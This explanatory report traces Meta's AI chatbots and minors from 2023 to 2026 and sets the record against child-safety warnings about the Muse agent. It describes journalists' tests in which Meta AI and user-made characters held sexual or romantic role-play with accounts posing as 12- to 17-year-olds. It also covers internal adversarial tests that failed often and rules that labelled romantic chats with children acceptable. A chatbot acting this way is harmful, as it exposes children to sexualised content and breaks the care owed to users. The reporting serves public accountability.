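# Meta's AI chatbots and minors, 2023 to 2026: the record behind the Muse child safety warnings

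## Meta's chatbots, the Muse agent and who may use them

In November 2026, AI experts and campaigners for children's online safety warned that Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta offers only to adults, creates severe risks for children and teenagers. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported the warning on 13 November, after three years of argument over Meta's chatbots and young users. How much of the warning comes from that earlier record, and how much from Muse itself?

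Since 2023, Meta has been adding chatbots to its apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These products have similar names but different age limits, so a fault in one does not necessarily exist in another.

### The chatbots

The first of these chatbots appeared on 27 September 2023 at Meta's Connect conference. Meta released a general assistant, Meta AI, and a set of AI characters, which were chatbots with a persona, some with celebrity faces. Users typed to a character in a messaging app, and it replied with text and facial expressions. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a Dungeons and Dragons-style game on stage with a virtual Snoop Dogg, then showed more than a dozen other avatars based on people such as Tom Brady, Paris Hilton and the YouTuber MrBeast. The game was an example of role-play, in which the chatbot acts out a part in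 a story with the user. Meta promoted role-play from the first day, and it later got the company into serious trouble.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey the following month, Meta (2023) counted 28 characters besides Meta AI, all in a test release for users in the United States. Meta AI searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and made images, while the characters had "more personality, opinions, and interests". The minimum age for all of Meta's generative AI features was 13, and the company wrote that it was retraining its models to suit everyone that age or older.

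In July 2024 Meta opened AI Studio, a tool that lets users make AI characters and publish them for others to talk to, so Meta no longer wrote every persona on its platforms. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, reported that teenagers could talk to companion-like versions of Meta AI as well as the plain assistant. It judged the companion versions unsafe for anyone under 18.

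Meta AI began as a test and is now built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and it also has its own app. Minors still use it, with Meta's permission. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company began letting parents see the topics their children raise in the app, but not the conversations.

### Muse the agent and Muse Spark the model

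Meta uses the name Muse for both a model and a product. Muse Spark is a large language model, the trained system that generates the replies. Muse is the product Meta built on it, with an app, a memory and the ability to take actions.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, its first model since hiring Alexandr Wang to run its AI work (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Ars Technica described it as a clean break from Llama, the family of models behind Meta's earlier chatbots (*Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta put it straight into the Meta AI app, according to the company's release (reprinted in Brand Spur, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Wang said the update would help with personal agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent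 work continues*, 2026), and Meta launched one six days later.

The chatbots behind the scandals of 2025 ran on Llama models that Meta has since replaced, so their transcripts are poor evidence of how Muse responds, though better evidence of what Meta was willing to release and to whom. Tests of the current Meta AI app would bear on Muse more directly, because the same family of models generates the replies, whether to a fourteen-year-old in the app or to an adult using Muse.

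Muse launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. An AI agent, unlike a chatbot, takes actions. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives the example of an email. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent could in theory read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it. People write to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, much as they would text a friend. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Within weeks, users were posting that Muse had cancelled forgotten subscriptions and negotiated a lower internet bill, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

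Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) mostly describes how the company means to prevent the damage an agent with that much access can do. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse uses passwords without being able to read them, and it asks before it sends an email or buys something. These are sensible defences against theft and expensive mistakes, but they do very little about the age of the user, since a request for approval protects the account holder only if the account holder answers it. The announcement calls Muse an agent "built for everyone" and gives no minimum age, although Meta published a separate post on safety alongside it.

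Muse also launched in Canada in September, according to TechRadar. By mid-November it had reached Japan and Singapore, with India to follow.

### A mascot and a keychain

Meta's launch artwork for Muse shows a character called Jolly in MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Users can replace this default character. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported at launch that they name their agent, create its avatar and set how it communicates. Later in September, Zuckerberg added Muse Realtime Avatar, which lets users talk aloud with an avatar of their choice.

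Adults like Muse's cute character too, although it is easy to see it as bait for children. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who named his Muse Moneypenny after the secretary in the James Bond films, argues in *Meta's Amusing Muse* (2026) that the avatar is part of what makes the product work. He writes that when a person hands over tasks and goes back and forth about them, it feels natural to be talking to something, if not someone. The avatar also shows the user when Muse is busy. The design therefore has a plausible purpose for adults, but it can still appeal to a ten-year-old.

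The resemblance to a toy is stronger in Muse Charm, the small device for talking to Muse that Zuckerberg unveiled on 23 September 2026. Two headlines soon compared it to the Tamagotchi, the 1990s keychain toy on which children looked after a digital pet: TechRadar's *Meta just announced an AI Tamagotchi*, on 24 September, and *Meta's Muse Charm has everyone captivated with its Tamagotchi style* (Diaz, 2026), on 25 September. Both articles were positive. Gadget reviewers had therefore compared the device to a toy seven weeks before the November warning.

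The Charm went on sale on 3 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), so the campaigners in November were judging a product nobody could yet buy. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) lists a two-inch touchscreen that shows the user's Muse as a small animated character, front and back cameras, microphones, a fingerprint sensor and a mobile connection that lets the device work away from a phone. Meta sells it for $299, only in the United States and only to buyers aged 18 or over.

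Meta says that the cameras take pictures only when the user asks or taps the screen. That assurance does not cover the microphones, and Meta markets the Charm partly as a notetaker for meetings, which involves listening to whoever is in the room. The device can therefore record children who do not own one. The age limit applies at purchase, so an adult can buy a Charm and give it to a child. The fingerprint lock should at least make casual borrowing harder.

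### How a platform learns a user's age

These limits, 13 for the chatbots and 18 for Muse, depend on Meta knowing a user's age. Age assurance means any method of finding this out. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. Software can also estimate age from behaviour, such as whom a user follows or what friends write on the user's birthday, or from a short video of the user's face. The strictest method is to require an identity document.

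A stated birthday is weak evidence of age because a child can easily lie and may lose the account by telling the truth. The age limit of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, an American law that protects the data of children under that age. Social media companies have generally responded by telling younger children not to use their services, but many have done so anyway. In a complaint that Senator Markey's office (2023) summarised that December, 33 states alleged that Meta had known for years that millions of children under 13 were using its services. This allegation is more damaging than a claim that some children get around the age limit, because it concerns what the company knew.

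A false birthday can also make a child appear to be an adult years later. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will be listed as 18 at age 15. If an adults-only product takes the user's age from an existing Meta account, it will treat that 15-year-old as an adult. Muse can draw on Facebook and Instagram through the user's Meta login.

Stronger age checks also have drawbacks. An identity check requires users to give a sensitive document to a company that already knows a great deal about them, and it excludes adults who have no such document. Age estimates based on a person's face or behaviour distinguish a nine-year-old from a 30-year-old fairly well, but they are much worse at distinguishing a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, as Muse's age limit requires.

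### Companion chatbots and minors

Most of the worry about teenagers' access concerns companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A Common Sense Media survey, quoted by Markey (2025) in a letter to Zuckerberg, found that 72 percent of teenagers had used one at least once. That figure counts those who tried one briefly together with those who use one every night, so it measures reach and is weak evidence of dependence. Markey conceded in the same letter that researchers had had little time to study the effects.

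The case for concern therefore rests on what psychologists already know about children and on how the products work. A companion chatbot is always available and nearly always agreeable. Common Sense Media, writing about AI toys, argues that this can make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. Friends get bored or take offence, and learning to cope with that is a good part of growing up. Privacy is the other worry. Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against commercial pressure on children, says in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that children often confide in a favourite toy without fully understanding that it records them.

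Both of those last points come from research on toys for young children, so they apply only partly to teenagers, who know that a phone app is not a toy. Meta describes Muse as an agent that runs errands, not as a companion chatbot. But it has a name, a face and a voice that the user picks, it remembers what people mention in passing, and it brings things up unasked, all features that make companion chatbots engaging. The 72 percent figure doesn't show whether teenagers would treat an agent that books flights as a friend, and that question remains open.

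### Senator Markey's letter of September 2023

Some of these worries predate any scandal about Meta's chatbots. On 27 September 2023, the day Meta launched the chatbots, Markey (2023), a Democrat from Massachusetts with a long interest in children's privacy, wrote to Zuckerberg asking Meta to pause their release until it understood their effect on young users. Three days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta was planning dozens of chatbots, some with "sassy" personalities, to attract a younger audience.

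Markey's argument was largely about advertising. Children and teenagers are bad at recognising advertisements that look like ordinary content, and a chatbot could include one in a friendly reply, tailored to what it had learned about the user. Because talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, users stay longer, share more personal information and become more valuable to advertisers. The letter does not mention sexual or romantic conversation, the subject of the later scandals.

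Markey based his request for a pause on "Meta's past treatment of young people online". He cited Messenger Kids, an app for children aged 6 to 12 in which a design flaw had let children join chats with strangers. He made this argument before Meta's chatbots had a record of their own. Campaigners in 2026 had far more to cite, but they would probably have distrusted Muse even without the events of 2025.

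Meta answered on 25 October, a week after Markey's deadline and a month after the chatbots came out. It listed safeguards: a notice to parents the first time a teenager chatted with an AI, a guide to generative AI for teenagers, and chats that look different from those with people. Markey had asked Meta to promise not to train the chatbots on young users' data, but Meta called it "imperative" to build its models on data from teenagers as well as adults. Meta said it had no specific plans for advertisements inside the chatbots' answers but might use the conversations to personalise advertising elsewhere. Markey had also asked for research on the social and emotional effects on young people, and Meta named none. Two years later he complained that Meta had ignored that question, which is slightly unfair, since the reply mentions regular consultation with two advisory councils on youth and safety.

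Compared with that letter, Muse's terms are better in one respect. Meta says that it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems and that users can opt out of having theirs train its models. But Meta also told Markey in 2023 that, as a safeguard, Meta AI could not message a person first. Muse makes suggestions unprompted, and Meta advertises this as one of its advantages.

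## April 2025: reports of sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors

On 26 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz that found Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who appeared to be under 18. Campaigners, senators and state prosecutors relied on it in nearly everything they wrote to Meta that spring.

### The Journal's test conversations

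The Journal started testing after it learned that people inside Meta were uneasy about the chatbots, according to Information Age's *Meta’s celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users* reports that the Journal's reporters set up accounts to represent users of different ages and held hundreds of conversations. The work took several months. For the minors' accounts, testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

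They tested both Meta AI and AI characters. By then Meta AI could speak in the voices of celebrities, including the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena. The voices were newer than the celebrity characters of 2023, which Meta had withdrawn in less than a year. TechSpot reported that some of the voice deals reached seven figures. Meta had assured the celebrities that it would not use their voices for sexually explicit conversations.

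Meta AI took part in explicit role-play with testers posing as minors. According to a letter to Zuckerberg from more than 80 organisations, which Fairplay (2025) published on 7 May, one account was registered to a 13-year-old boy, and Meta AI worked his age into the scene and mentioned the need to hide from parents. When another tester said she was a 14-year-old girl, Meta AI asked her in Cena's voice to confirm that she wanted to continue, then produced a scene that the Journal called graphic and did not print. In Bell's voice, it played her character from Disney's *Frozen* in a romantic scene with a supposed 12-year-old. Disney demanded that Meta stop.

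A second problem was that some of the AI characters presented themselves as children. One was a 12-year-old boy and another was a girl in eighth grade, who steered the conversation towards sex. Attorneys general's offices from 28 states summarised these results in a letter that the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) sent to Meta on 27 May. They wrote that the vast majority of the user-made characters engaged in sexual scenarios with adults. Meta had approved these characters and recommended them as popular.

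The attorneys general feared that adults could use such characters to practise grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse the child. No child takes part in these conversations, and the letter gives no evidence that practising this way leads to abuse, though few people would want a company to offer that kind of practice.

In their letter, the attorneys general also read too much into one exchange. A tester asked Meta AI, still in Cena's voice, what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan, and it described Cena's arrest and the end of his career. The attorneys general said this demonstrated that the tool was aware of doing something illegal. But a language model asked to continue a story will produce a likely next scene, such as an arrest in this case. The exchange does show that the model could connect the fan's age with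 a crime and that no safeguard then stopped the role-play.

Meta could have noticed a minor in these tests from the date of birth on the account or from the age the tester gave in conversation. The account registered to a 13-year-old is harder for Meta to explain, because its own records listed the user as a child. For Muse, the ages given in conversation matter more. An adults-only agent should have few accounts registered to minors, so a passing remark may be the only sign that a child is using it. In 2025 Meta AI, which ran on an older model, responded to such remarks by writing the age into the role-play.

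### ParentsTogether Action and other early tests

Two days after the Journal's article, the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action published its own test of Meta AI in *Parent Advisory* (2025). A researcher posing as a 14-year-old told the chatbot her age and asked what to wear on a date with someone she had met online, and it responded encouragingly. When she asked it to role-play the date, it took the part of a 24-year-old man who offered her wine and started kissing her. It also approved of her lying to her parents and dismissed her worry that they would object to the age difference.

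The group published screenshots that show how little the researcher did to get these replies. She said she was 14, asked an ordinary question and proposed a role-play, as a real 14-year-old might well do. But the advisory describes only one conversation, and it does not mention how often the researcher tried or whether other attempts ended differently. The group was also launching an open letter against Meta at the same time. Meta had already changed its chatbots by the time the Journal's article appeared, but the advisory gives no date for the test, so it cannot show whether those changes worked.

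Reporters had noticed problems with user-made characters well before April. In the week that Meta opened AI Studio in 2024, a Business Insider reporter spent a day messaging the characters and joked about having six boyfriends and four girlfriends. Nobody in that test posed as a minor, but it showed how readily the characters turned to romance. According to Scribe Wilcox's *How Dr. Strange entered my DMs*, the magazine Fast Company reported in February 2025 that Meta was poorly moderating suggestive characters, including some that users had designed to be underage. *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) summarizes the same report as saying that Instagram's bots could become hyper-sexual while appearing as children. The Fast Company report came out two months before the Journal's article, so that part of the article is unlikely to have surprised Meta.

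The letters that followed in April and May added political weight but almost no new evidence. Fairplay's letter had an unusual range of co-signatories, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the consumer group Public Citizen. The attorneys general cited the Journal's article for almost every factual claim about the chatbots. Only Fast Company and ParentsTogether Action had done separate tests, both much smaller than the Journal's.

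### The warnings inside Meta

The Journal also reported that Meta staff had seen the problem and that people in several departments had raised concerns, according to *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025). *Meta’s AI Chatbots Using Celebrities’ Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters* (Jackson, 2025) quotes an internal note in which one employee wrote that there were multiple examples of the AI breaking its rules within a few prompts, even after a user gave an age of 13.

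Staff also warned about management's decision to make an exception for romantic role-play in Meta's ban on explicit chatbot content. They cautioned that the exception gave adults access to sexualised underage characters and gave minors access to chatbots that would role-play sex with them. Some also worried about companionship with chatbots, and pointed to research on parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments that people form with celebrities or fictional characters, which can become harmful if too intense. One employee argued that Meta should not test such features on young people whose brains were still developing.

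The attorneys general noted that Meta's guide to generative AI for parents did not mention companionship or romantic role-play, and that the company had assured parents that Meta AI was suitable for all ages.

The Journal reported that it was Zuckerberg who wanted the looser limits, and that he thought the chatbots were boring and pushed to make them more engaging. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he reportedly told staff. He also scolded managers for releasing features too slowly and wanted the chatbots to use people's profile data to keep conversations going, according to Tangermann, in *Zuckerberg’s AI Has Reportedly Been Horrifically Inappropriate With Children*.

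Meta disputed this account. Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* reported that a spokesperson denied the company had neglected safeguards. That denial is narrow, because a company can add some safeguards and still loosen others at its chief executive's request.

The Journal based the claim about Zuckerberg on unnamed sources. A Reuters report that August seemed to support it. In that report, two people said Zuckerberg had complained in senior meetings in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that, according to Common Dreams. But Horwitz also wrote the Reuters report and may have used some of the same sources, so it is weaker confirmation than another reporter's work would have been. Independent support came later from a court filing, according to which Zuckerberg had at first opposed parental controls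 for the chatbots (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).

Meta publicly defended loosening the limits, so the evidence for that policy does not depend only on anonymous sources. On 10 March 2025, six weeks before the Journal's article, Meta's head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, told an audience at the SXSW festival that the industry had gone too far with some guardrails and that Meta wanted to allow more freedom of expression. She was not defending sexual conversations with minors, and added that it was not "a free-for-all". 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* quoted the remarks.

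### Meta's defence and the figure of 0.02 percent

Meta criticized the Journal's testing but did not deny that its chatbots had produced the conversations. A spokesperson called the Journal's use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and implied that the reporters had spent hours manipulating it. Meta also called the testing unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. To support this, it said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02 percent of the replies that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025).

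Meta has a point about the limits of such tests. The Journal's reporters were trying to provoke the chatbots, so their tests can show that a failure is possible and roughly how much effort it takes. Even a complete tally of their hundreds of conversations would not show how often ordinary users run into one. It would be a misreading of the article to conclude that most teenagers' chats with Meta AI turned sexual.

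Meta's figure of 0.02 percent means that one reply in 5,000 contained sexual content. The number of children affected depends on how many replies there were and how they were spread across conversations. The attorneys general wrote that nearly a billion people used Meta AI every month, but did not say how many were minors. If, purely for illustration, ten million of them were under 18 and each received 50 replies in a month, 100,000 of those 500 million replies would contain sexual content. If these replies came in long role-plays with 20 each, there would be 5,000 such conversations, or 50,000 if each contained only two. Meta's percentage is consistent with both numbers, either of which would alarm a regulator.

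An average over all replies also doesn't show how often sexual content appears in role-play. Meta said that teenagers often use the chatbots for homework, and harmless homework answers lower the percentage. If one reply in a hundred belonged to a role-play, and all the sexual content occurred there, the rate within role-play would be 2 percent, which is the more relevant figure for parents whose child talks to AI characters every evening.

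The true figure would be lower than 0.02 percent if Meta's software counted factual answers about sex education as sexual content, and higher if it missed innuendo. The figure also leaves out children who signed up with a false adult birthday, because Meta would have counted their conversations as those of adults.

The number also conflicts with the word "hypothetical", because unless all of those replies were harmless or went to testers, real teenagers were receiving sexual content from Meta's chatbots, if rarely. Hours of manipulation also seem to have been unnecessary. The employee referred to a few prompts in an internal note, and the researcher at ParentsTogether Action needed no special technique. Teenagers often test limits for fun, so a safeguard that works only for users who never try to get around it is a poor one for 14-year-olds.

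In Meta's own adversarial tests, reported internally in June 2025, its product failed 66.8 percent of the time in the category of child sexual exploitation, according to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. That figure is a share of deliberate attempts to make the chatbots fail, whereas the 0.02 percent figure is a share of everything they wrote to minors. The two are compatible, since failures were rare in ordinary use but easy to provoke.

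### What Meta changed that spring

Meta made its first changes while the Journal was still working on the article. It cut off sexual role-play on Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio conversations in the licensed celebrity voices. According to Jackson, the Journal found that minors could still get around the new limits fairly easily.

Within days, 404 Media found a third change. On Tuesday 29 April, it tried to open AI Studio on Instagram from several accounts registered to users under 18 and got an error message saying the page was not available. Adult accounts could still open it. Meta did not immediately respond to questions about the block. Teenagers seem to have lost access to AI characters only briefly. In a later statement, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*, the company promised to limit teenagers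 to "a select group of AI characters for now", which would have been unnecessary if they still had no access.

Fairplay and its allies had asked Meta to withdraw companion chatbots from everyone under 18 and to remove any that imitated a child, and had written that no promise about guardrails or parental controls would be enough. Meta instead told Fox News that it had added guardrails, that parents could see whether their teenagers had been chatting with AIs, and that it did not allow AIs to present as under 18. The Journal had found several characters presenting as minors that Meta had approved, so that rule was either new or badly enforced.

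In the same statement, Meta said it prohibited "sexually explicit conversations with teens", wording that did not address romantic ones. The attorneys general asked Meta to say by 10 June whether any sexual or romantic role-play remained available to users under 18. Meta's internal rules still permitted romantic conversations with children at that point, as Reuters revealed in August.

The new limits applied to accounts registered to minors. Adults could still use Meta AI for romantic role-play and AI Studio for its user-made characters, and so could teenagers who had registered with a false adult birthday. There is a reasonable case for leaving these features available to adults, since adults may want such conversations and Meta had no obvious duty to forbid them.

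## August 2025: the internal rules on what chatbots could say to children

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made Meta's internal rules for its chatbots public on 14 August 2025. The rules, in a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the article, had moved to Reuters from the Wall Street Journal about two months earlier. He and a colleague later won a Pulitzer Prize for work that included the article, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

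### A rulebook for the people who train chatbots

The Content Risk Standards were more than 200 pages long and applied to Meta AI and to the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters article. Reuters took this list of approvals from the document itself rather than from an anonymous source.

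Meta's staff and contractors used the standards when they built and trained the chatbots. Horwitz explained how in an interview with Tech Policy Press, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025). One entry he described contained a user's prompt, a reply listed as acceptable, and an explanation of why. Other replies were listed as unacceptable. A reviewer who was unsure about a chatbot's reply could look for a similar case.

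A document like this affects a chatbot through the reviewers who apply it. Reviewers usually grade a model's replies or choose the better of two, and the developer then trains the model to produce more replies like the ones they preferred. Developers often train a second model to predict the reviewers' grades, which lets them grade far more replies than people could read. A label in the rulebook can therefore influence millions of conversations that no reviewer sees.

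Fortune (2025) reported a week before the Reuters article that Meta hires some of its reviewers through the outside platforms Outlier and Alignerr. The reviewers read real conversations so that Meta can fine-tune its models, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Four of these workers told Business Insider that many users wrote to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner. It is unclear whether those four worked from the Content Risk Standards, but reviewers in their position needed some rule about romance because users were bringing it up.

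Suppose a user who says she is 14 asks a chatbot to play her boyfriend. The model could play along, or decline and offer a different story. If the rulebook lists playing along as unacceptable, reviewers mark it down every time and training makes it rarer. If the rulebook allows both replies, reviewers choose on other grounds, such as which one does what the user asked, and may well prefer the romantic one. This hypothetical example shows how labeling a reply "acceptable" can encourage it even if nobody at Meta ordered it.

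The same labels could distort Meta's safety tests. In September, Markey (2025) asked the company whether its red teams, which try to make a chatbot fail, used the document. If they did, they may have recorded a romantic reply to a child as a pass. Meta's figure of 0.02 percent for sexual content in replies to minors may also leave out romantic replies that the rules permitted, since Meta might not have counted them as sexual.

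The standards are also more relevant to Muse than the April transcripts are, because a company can use the same written rules to train its next model.

### What the rules allowed and forbade

The published passages on minors contain two permissions and two bans. Jackson reported that they came from a section on users who describe themselves as children. The first and last rows of the table below apply to any "child", which seems to mean anyone under 18.

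| What the chatbot might do | Child under 13 | Teenager aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a romantic or sensual conversation | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Describe the child as attractive | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Describe the child as sexually desirable | Unacceptable | No ban in the published passages |
| Describe sexual actions to the child in role-play | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

In the extracts Reuters published, the age of 13 mattered only to the ban on describing younger children as sexually desirable. Meta may have banned such descriptions of teenagers elsewhere in the document. The extracts included no minimum age for romantic conversation. The samples of permitted role-play included physical intimacy but no explicit sexual act, and one sample of permitted praise was about the body of a child who said they were eight.

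These distinctions were difficult to apply. A reviewer had to decide whether a compliment to a ten-year-old suggested attractiveness, which was allowed, or sexual desirability, which was not. The difference between a sensual scene and a sexual one is hardly clearer. Careful reviewers could easily disagree, and a model trained on their grades would learn less precise versions of distinctions that were already strange.

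The rule allowing romantic conversations with a child was probably deliberate. The article *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes it together with a ban on describing sexual actions to a child. Whoever wrote both rules had evidently thought about sexual conversations with children and decided where they should stop.

The explicit scenes that the Journal's testers had obtained in April broke these rules, which forbade chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child. The rules may have allowed the romantic scene with a supposed 12-year-old. In April, outsiders had no way to tell which scenes Meta allowed, and both kinds seemed to come from a badly controlled chatbot.

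The rule for children under 13 is also odd because, as Markey pointed out, Meta does not allow them on its platforms. Meta evidently expected some to use them anyway. The published passages do not require the chatbot to end the conversation, or Meta to check the account, when a user claims to be eight. Markey asked whether Meta's chatbots would stop or flag a conversation in that situation.

Meta's standards also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, because no rule required accuracy, and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

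### How much the caveat excuses

The document said that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz explained to Hendrix that an acceptable reply might be a little unfortunate, but Meta would not change the model because of it. The standards therefore set a minimum, and describing them as an instruction to flirt with children overstates the case against Meta.

There are good reasons to write rules this way. A chatbot produces a huge number of mediocre replies, and if a company treated each one as a violation, its chatbot would soon refuse nearly everything. Reviewers need to know which bad replies matter. A clumsy poem or a tasteless joke can be acceptable in this sense even if nobody at Meta likes it.

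But the caveat works only for replies that do little harm. For dangerous replies, parents and regulators care about the minimum standard, and Meta's rules treated romantic conversation with a child as meeting it. A 13-year-old who receives such a reply can't tell whether Meta preferred it or only tolerated it.

The same standards barred Meta AI from giving definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". Meta classed this wording, which might expose it to complaints about bad advice, as "unacceptable". It put some statements to children in the same category, so it had considered that subject and still classed romantic conversation with children as acceptable. Given the caveat, the standards are not evidence that Meta wanted these conversations, but the caveat does not explain why the company was prepared to tolerate them.

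### Meta's response

After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples and notes in question were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta deleted the passages only after Reuters asked about them, but before the article was published, so Markey's letter is slightly wrong to say that Meta waited until the report made the rules public.

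After the article was published, Meta added to this defence in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025). The company said that its policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. It said there were also hundreds of examples, notes and annotations, "separate from the policies", in which teams were grappling with hypothetical scenarios. A spokesperson also told Semafor that the erroneous notes had been added to the underlying policy document.

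This account could be partly true. People who approve a 200-page document do not always read every line, and a junior employee may have added examples after the lawyers had finished. According to Horwitz, Meta's position was that senior policy staff never intended to authorise such conversations. But the rule on romantic conversations stated generally what was acceptable, and Meta had to delete that as well as the examples. The distinction between the notes and the policies also matters little if reviewers worked from the notes, because they would have approved replies that, according to Meta, its real policy banned.

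Markey asked Meta to describe how examples got into the document and who approved them. An honest answer would largely settle whether the passages were a mistake. Earlier versions of the document would also help, by showing when the permission first appeared and whether anyone objected to it.

Stone also admitted that Meta had inconsistently enforced what he described as an existing ban on such conversations with minors. One would expect this inconsistency if the policy forbade what the training manual allowed. The admission is easier to believe than the claim that the notes had little to do with policy, and it fits the April tests, in which chatbots sometimes asked a supposed minor for confirmation and then carried on.

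Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged. Chatbots could still engage in romantic role-play with adults and give false information. The company also declined to release the updated document. Outsiders knew that Meta had deleted the permission for romantic conversations with children, but not whether a chatbot now had to refuse a romantic request from a 14-year-old, change the subject or do something else.

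The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to what behavior to expect from these systems. Publishing them would show people who want to get around the rules exactly where the limits are. That is a weak reason for withholding the rules on romance with children, because a simple ban would give an abuser little to work with. Without the current version, outsiders also cannot tell how much of the 2025 document remains in the rules for the models that power Muse.

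### Hosting speech and generating it

Meta's older services mostly carry what other people write. Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that producing troubling content is different from allowing a user to post it. The legal question was not yet settled, she said, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". She said she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of this material, such as the passage on race.

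The legal uncertainty comes largely from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It does not cover a company's own words, so Meta loses that protection if a chatbot's reply counts as Meta's speech, although a plaintiff would still have to prove that the reply was unlawful and caused harm. Hendrix raised with Horwitz another argument available to companies and some civil society groups, that a chatbot's output may reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users, and that users may have a right to receive it.

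AI Studio complicates Douek's distinction, because a user designs the character but a Meta model writes every reply. If a user-made character flirts with a child, both the user and Meta have contributed, since Meta trained the model, supplied the template and set the rules. No user designs Meta AI, so there is no such person to share the blame with Meta.

Horwitz pointed out that Meta's rules were stricter for its AI than for users in some cases and looser in others. A user could probably post a sexualised fan picture of the singer Taylor Swift, he told Hendrix, but Meta AI had to refuse to make one. Yet the standards let chatbots write to children in terms that would clearly have broken Meta's rules if an adult had used them with a child on Instagram. That same summer, Meta had carried out what Belanger (2025), in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, called arguably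 its biggest purge of child predators from Facebook and Instagram.

The same sentence carries less immediate risk from a chatbot than from an adult, because a chatbot cannot meet or assault a child. But a child who gets used to romantic attention from an adult-sounding chatbot may find it less alarming from an adult. The evidence for that effect is thin, though that does not seem a good reason to expose children to the risk.

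### Why a written rule mattered more than failed tests

In April, Meta had responded to the Journal's findings by criticising the tests as manufactured. Reuters based its August report on a document that Meta had written and confirmed was real, so the company could not make the same criticism.

When a chatbot fails a test, the cause can be an unusual prompt or a weak filter that nobody had noticed, and the company can apologise and fix the fault. A written rule is harder to explain as an accident because people wrote and approved it, and they can say why. Horwitz told Hendrix that it is hard for a company to call such content a mistake when its own system produces it, and harder still when its policy, safety, legal and ethics staff have written guidelines that seem to allow it.

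Senators now focused on how the rules had been approved, whereas after a test they would more naturally have asked what had gone wrong with the chatbot. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he could not believe that multiple people had approved the idea. His Republican colleague Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of the standards and asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force.

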